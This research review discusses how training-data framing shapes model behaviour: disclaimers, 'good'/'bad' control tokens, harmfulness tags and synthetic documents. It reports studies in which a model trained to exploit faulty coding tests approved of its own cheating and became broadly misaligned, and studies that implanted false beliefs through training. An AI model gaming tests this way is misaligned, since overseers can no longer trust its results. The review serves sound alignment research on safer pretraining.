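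This control suggests that giving the model a benign interpretation of the behaviour could prevent broad misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to do this in advance through documents. They generated about 56,000 texts that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them with an equal amount of web text. They then trained the model by trial and error on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating.

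After training on the documents, the model described reward hacking favourably, held to this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became broadly misaligned, and it scored higher on a 0-to-1 misalignment scale (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than cheating models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). By contrast, a sentence in the training prompt permitting the model to cheat prevented most of the misalignment.

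Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can create a new association but have trouble replacing an old one. In a second test, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had no reason to connect with it, and models that later learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny's texts approved of cheating, so an unclear stance didn't cause the earlier failure. The model had learned to repeat the stance, but this didn't control how it generalised from later experience.

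A developer who wants to know whether rewritten documents have taught a model to oppose a harm should therefore do more than ask for its opinion. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap between direct and indirect tests of simple facts. After training on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. In a game that used their yes-or-no answers to identify the capital, the result was the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

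### Stating the stance with a marker

Some methods label text explicitly, so the model doesn't have to infer the stance from prose. For *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had a classifier score each sentence of a corpus, then put a control token meaning "good" or "bad" before each one, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. They trained the model on all the sentences and gave it the "good" token at generation time to prompt acceptable text. Maini and colleagues report that this produced less toxic output than fine-tuning did, in models of around 100 million parameters.

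These tokens, unlike a fixed disclaimer, vary from sentence to sentence, even when the subject stays the same. A model that ignored them would predict the text less well, so minimizing the loss pushes it to use them. In the neighbour's rebuttal, the quoted demand could get the "bad" token and her answer the "good" one, and the model would train on both.

The method depends on the scorer that assigns the tokens. If a toxicity classifier gave the neighbour's answer the "bad" token because it names the families and mentions arson, the model would learn to associate counter-speech with propaganda. When the developer asked for good text, the model would then produce less counter-speech as well as less propaganda.

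Maini and colleagues' harmfulness tag marks whole passages rather than single sentences. They compared adding the tag during pretraining with adding it only when the model learned to follow instructions. After further training on school mathematics, the model that saw the tag in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, and the other complied with about 30%. The researchers conclude that the association between the tag and harm has to form during pretraining to survive later changes. They also tried tags amounting to 3%, 5% and 10% of a passage's length, and 5% worked best.

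Timing may not explain the whole gap. The model with an 8% rate had apparently also trained on rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons, which lower the rate even without tags. The paper describes the other model's pretraining as standard. If that means it didn't train on those documents, the two models differed in their training data as well as in when the tag was introduced. A fair test would give both models the same documents and change only when the tag is introduced.

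The tag also records a harm score, which doesn't necessarily reflect stance, so a court record could get the same tag as a pamphlet. A developer who wanted the model to learn the difference could use one marker for passages that promote a harm and another for passages that report or oppose it. This would need a scorer that can distinguish the two, but an occasional mistake would do less damage than deletion, because the mislabeled page would stay in the corpus.

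### From fine-tuning to ordinary pretraining

Most of these experiments trained a model on many similar documents in a short period, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes a few pages on a subject with billions on everything else.

| Work | Model at the start | Text on the subject | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Finished, 70 billion parameters | Half of the training documents, about 20 million tokens | Disclaimers |
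| Hu and colleagues | Pretrained, several sizes | All of it, 92 or 150 million tokens | Claims about Claude |
| Jose and Stastny | Finished, 70 billion parameters | Half, about 200 million tokens | Presence of approving documents |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire posts | Qwen3.5 | 1.76%, about 4,500 tokens | Truth of the posts |
| Betley and colleagues | Finished, GPT-4o | All of it, 6,000 examples | Purpose of the request |
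| *Alignment Pretraining* | Untrained, 6.9 billion parameters | About 1%, 5.5 billion tokens | Behaviour of AI characters |
| Maini and colleagues, tags | Untrained, 1.7 billion parameters | Passages scored as unsafe | When the tag appears |

Training heavily on one claim can make a model bring it up where it is barely relevant. Without countermeasures, Slocum and colleagues' models mentioned the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions. The researchers reduced this by mixing in web pages and by starting each document with a marker that they left out of the loss, but the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training. A model that has recently trained on thousands of pages about one claim may repeat it because the subject is prominent, however the pages framed it.

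The finding on disclaimers probably exaggerates how little framing matters in pretraining. Models typically came to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all supported it. A claim that appears on thousands of web pages usually has critics as well as supporters, and the contrast between them pushes a model to learn who says what. The finding may apply more directly to obscure rumours. If the only page about a rumour is a fact-checker's article that quotes it, the model has no other source showing that the rumour is false, and it could learn the rumour from the correction.

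Making models larger is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Across models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, Slocum and colleagues found that larger ones believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. The researchers tested only factual claims, and they acknowledge that beliefs about values may behave differently. None of these experiments tested how a disclaimer affects a demand such as "They should be driven out," as opposed to a factual claim such as "They set the fires."

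Hu and colleagues name the large volume of synthetic text as a key limitation of their work. *Alignment Pretraining* makes their main result more credible, because depictions of AI behaviour also had an effect when they were only 1% of a model's training text. But 1% is a large share for one subject, and the synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions. The paper also found that adding the favourable stories only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so late text may have a disproportionate effect. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of such late additions often faded after further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

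The insecure code experiment is the hardest to apply to web pages. In a conversation, the model trains on the assistant's replies and may draw conclusions about how it should behave. A web page is written by somebody else, so the model need not infer anything about its own character from the pamphleteer's contempt. Framing could matter less in pretraining than in Betley and colleagues' experiment, because the model may draw fewer conclusions about itself that framing would need to prevent.

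The direct test is still the one proposed earlier, which puts the same harmful claims in supporting and opposing contexts. It should also vary whether the objection comes before or after the quotation, since an objection can affect the loss on the quoted words only if it comes before them. If order matters, developers who rewrite documents could put the criticism first with almost no extra work.

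Developers can also mask the quoted demand so that they don't have to rely on the result. Masking removes the middle term of the loss and keeps the last one, but the scorer would then have to find where the quotation begins and ends.
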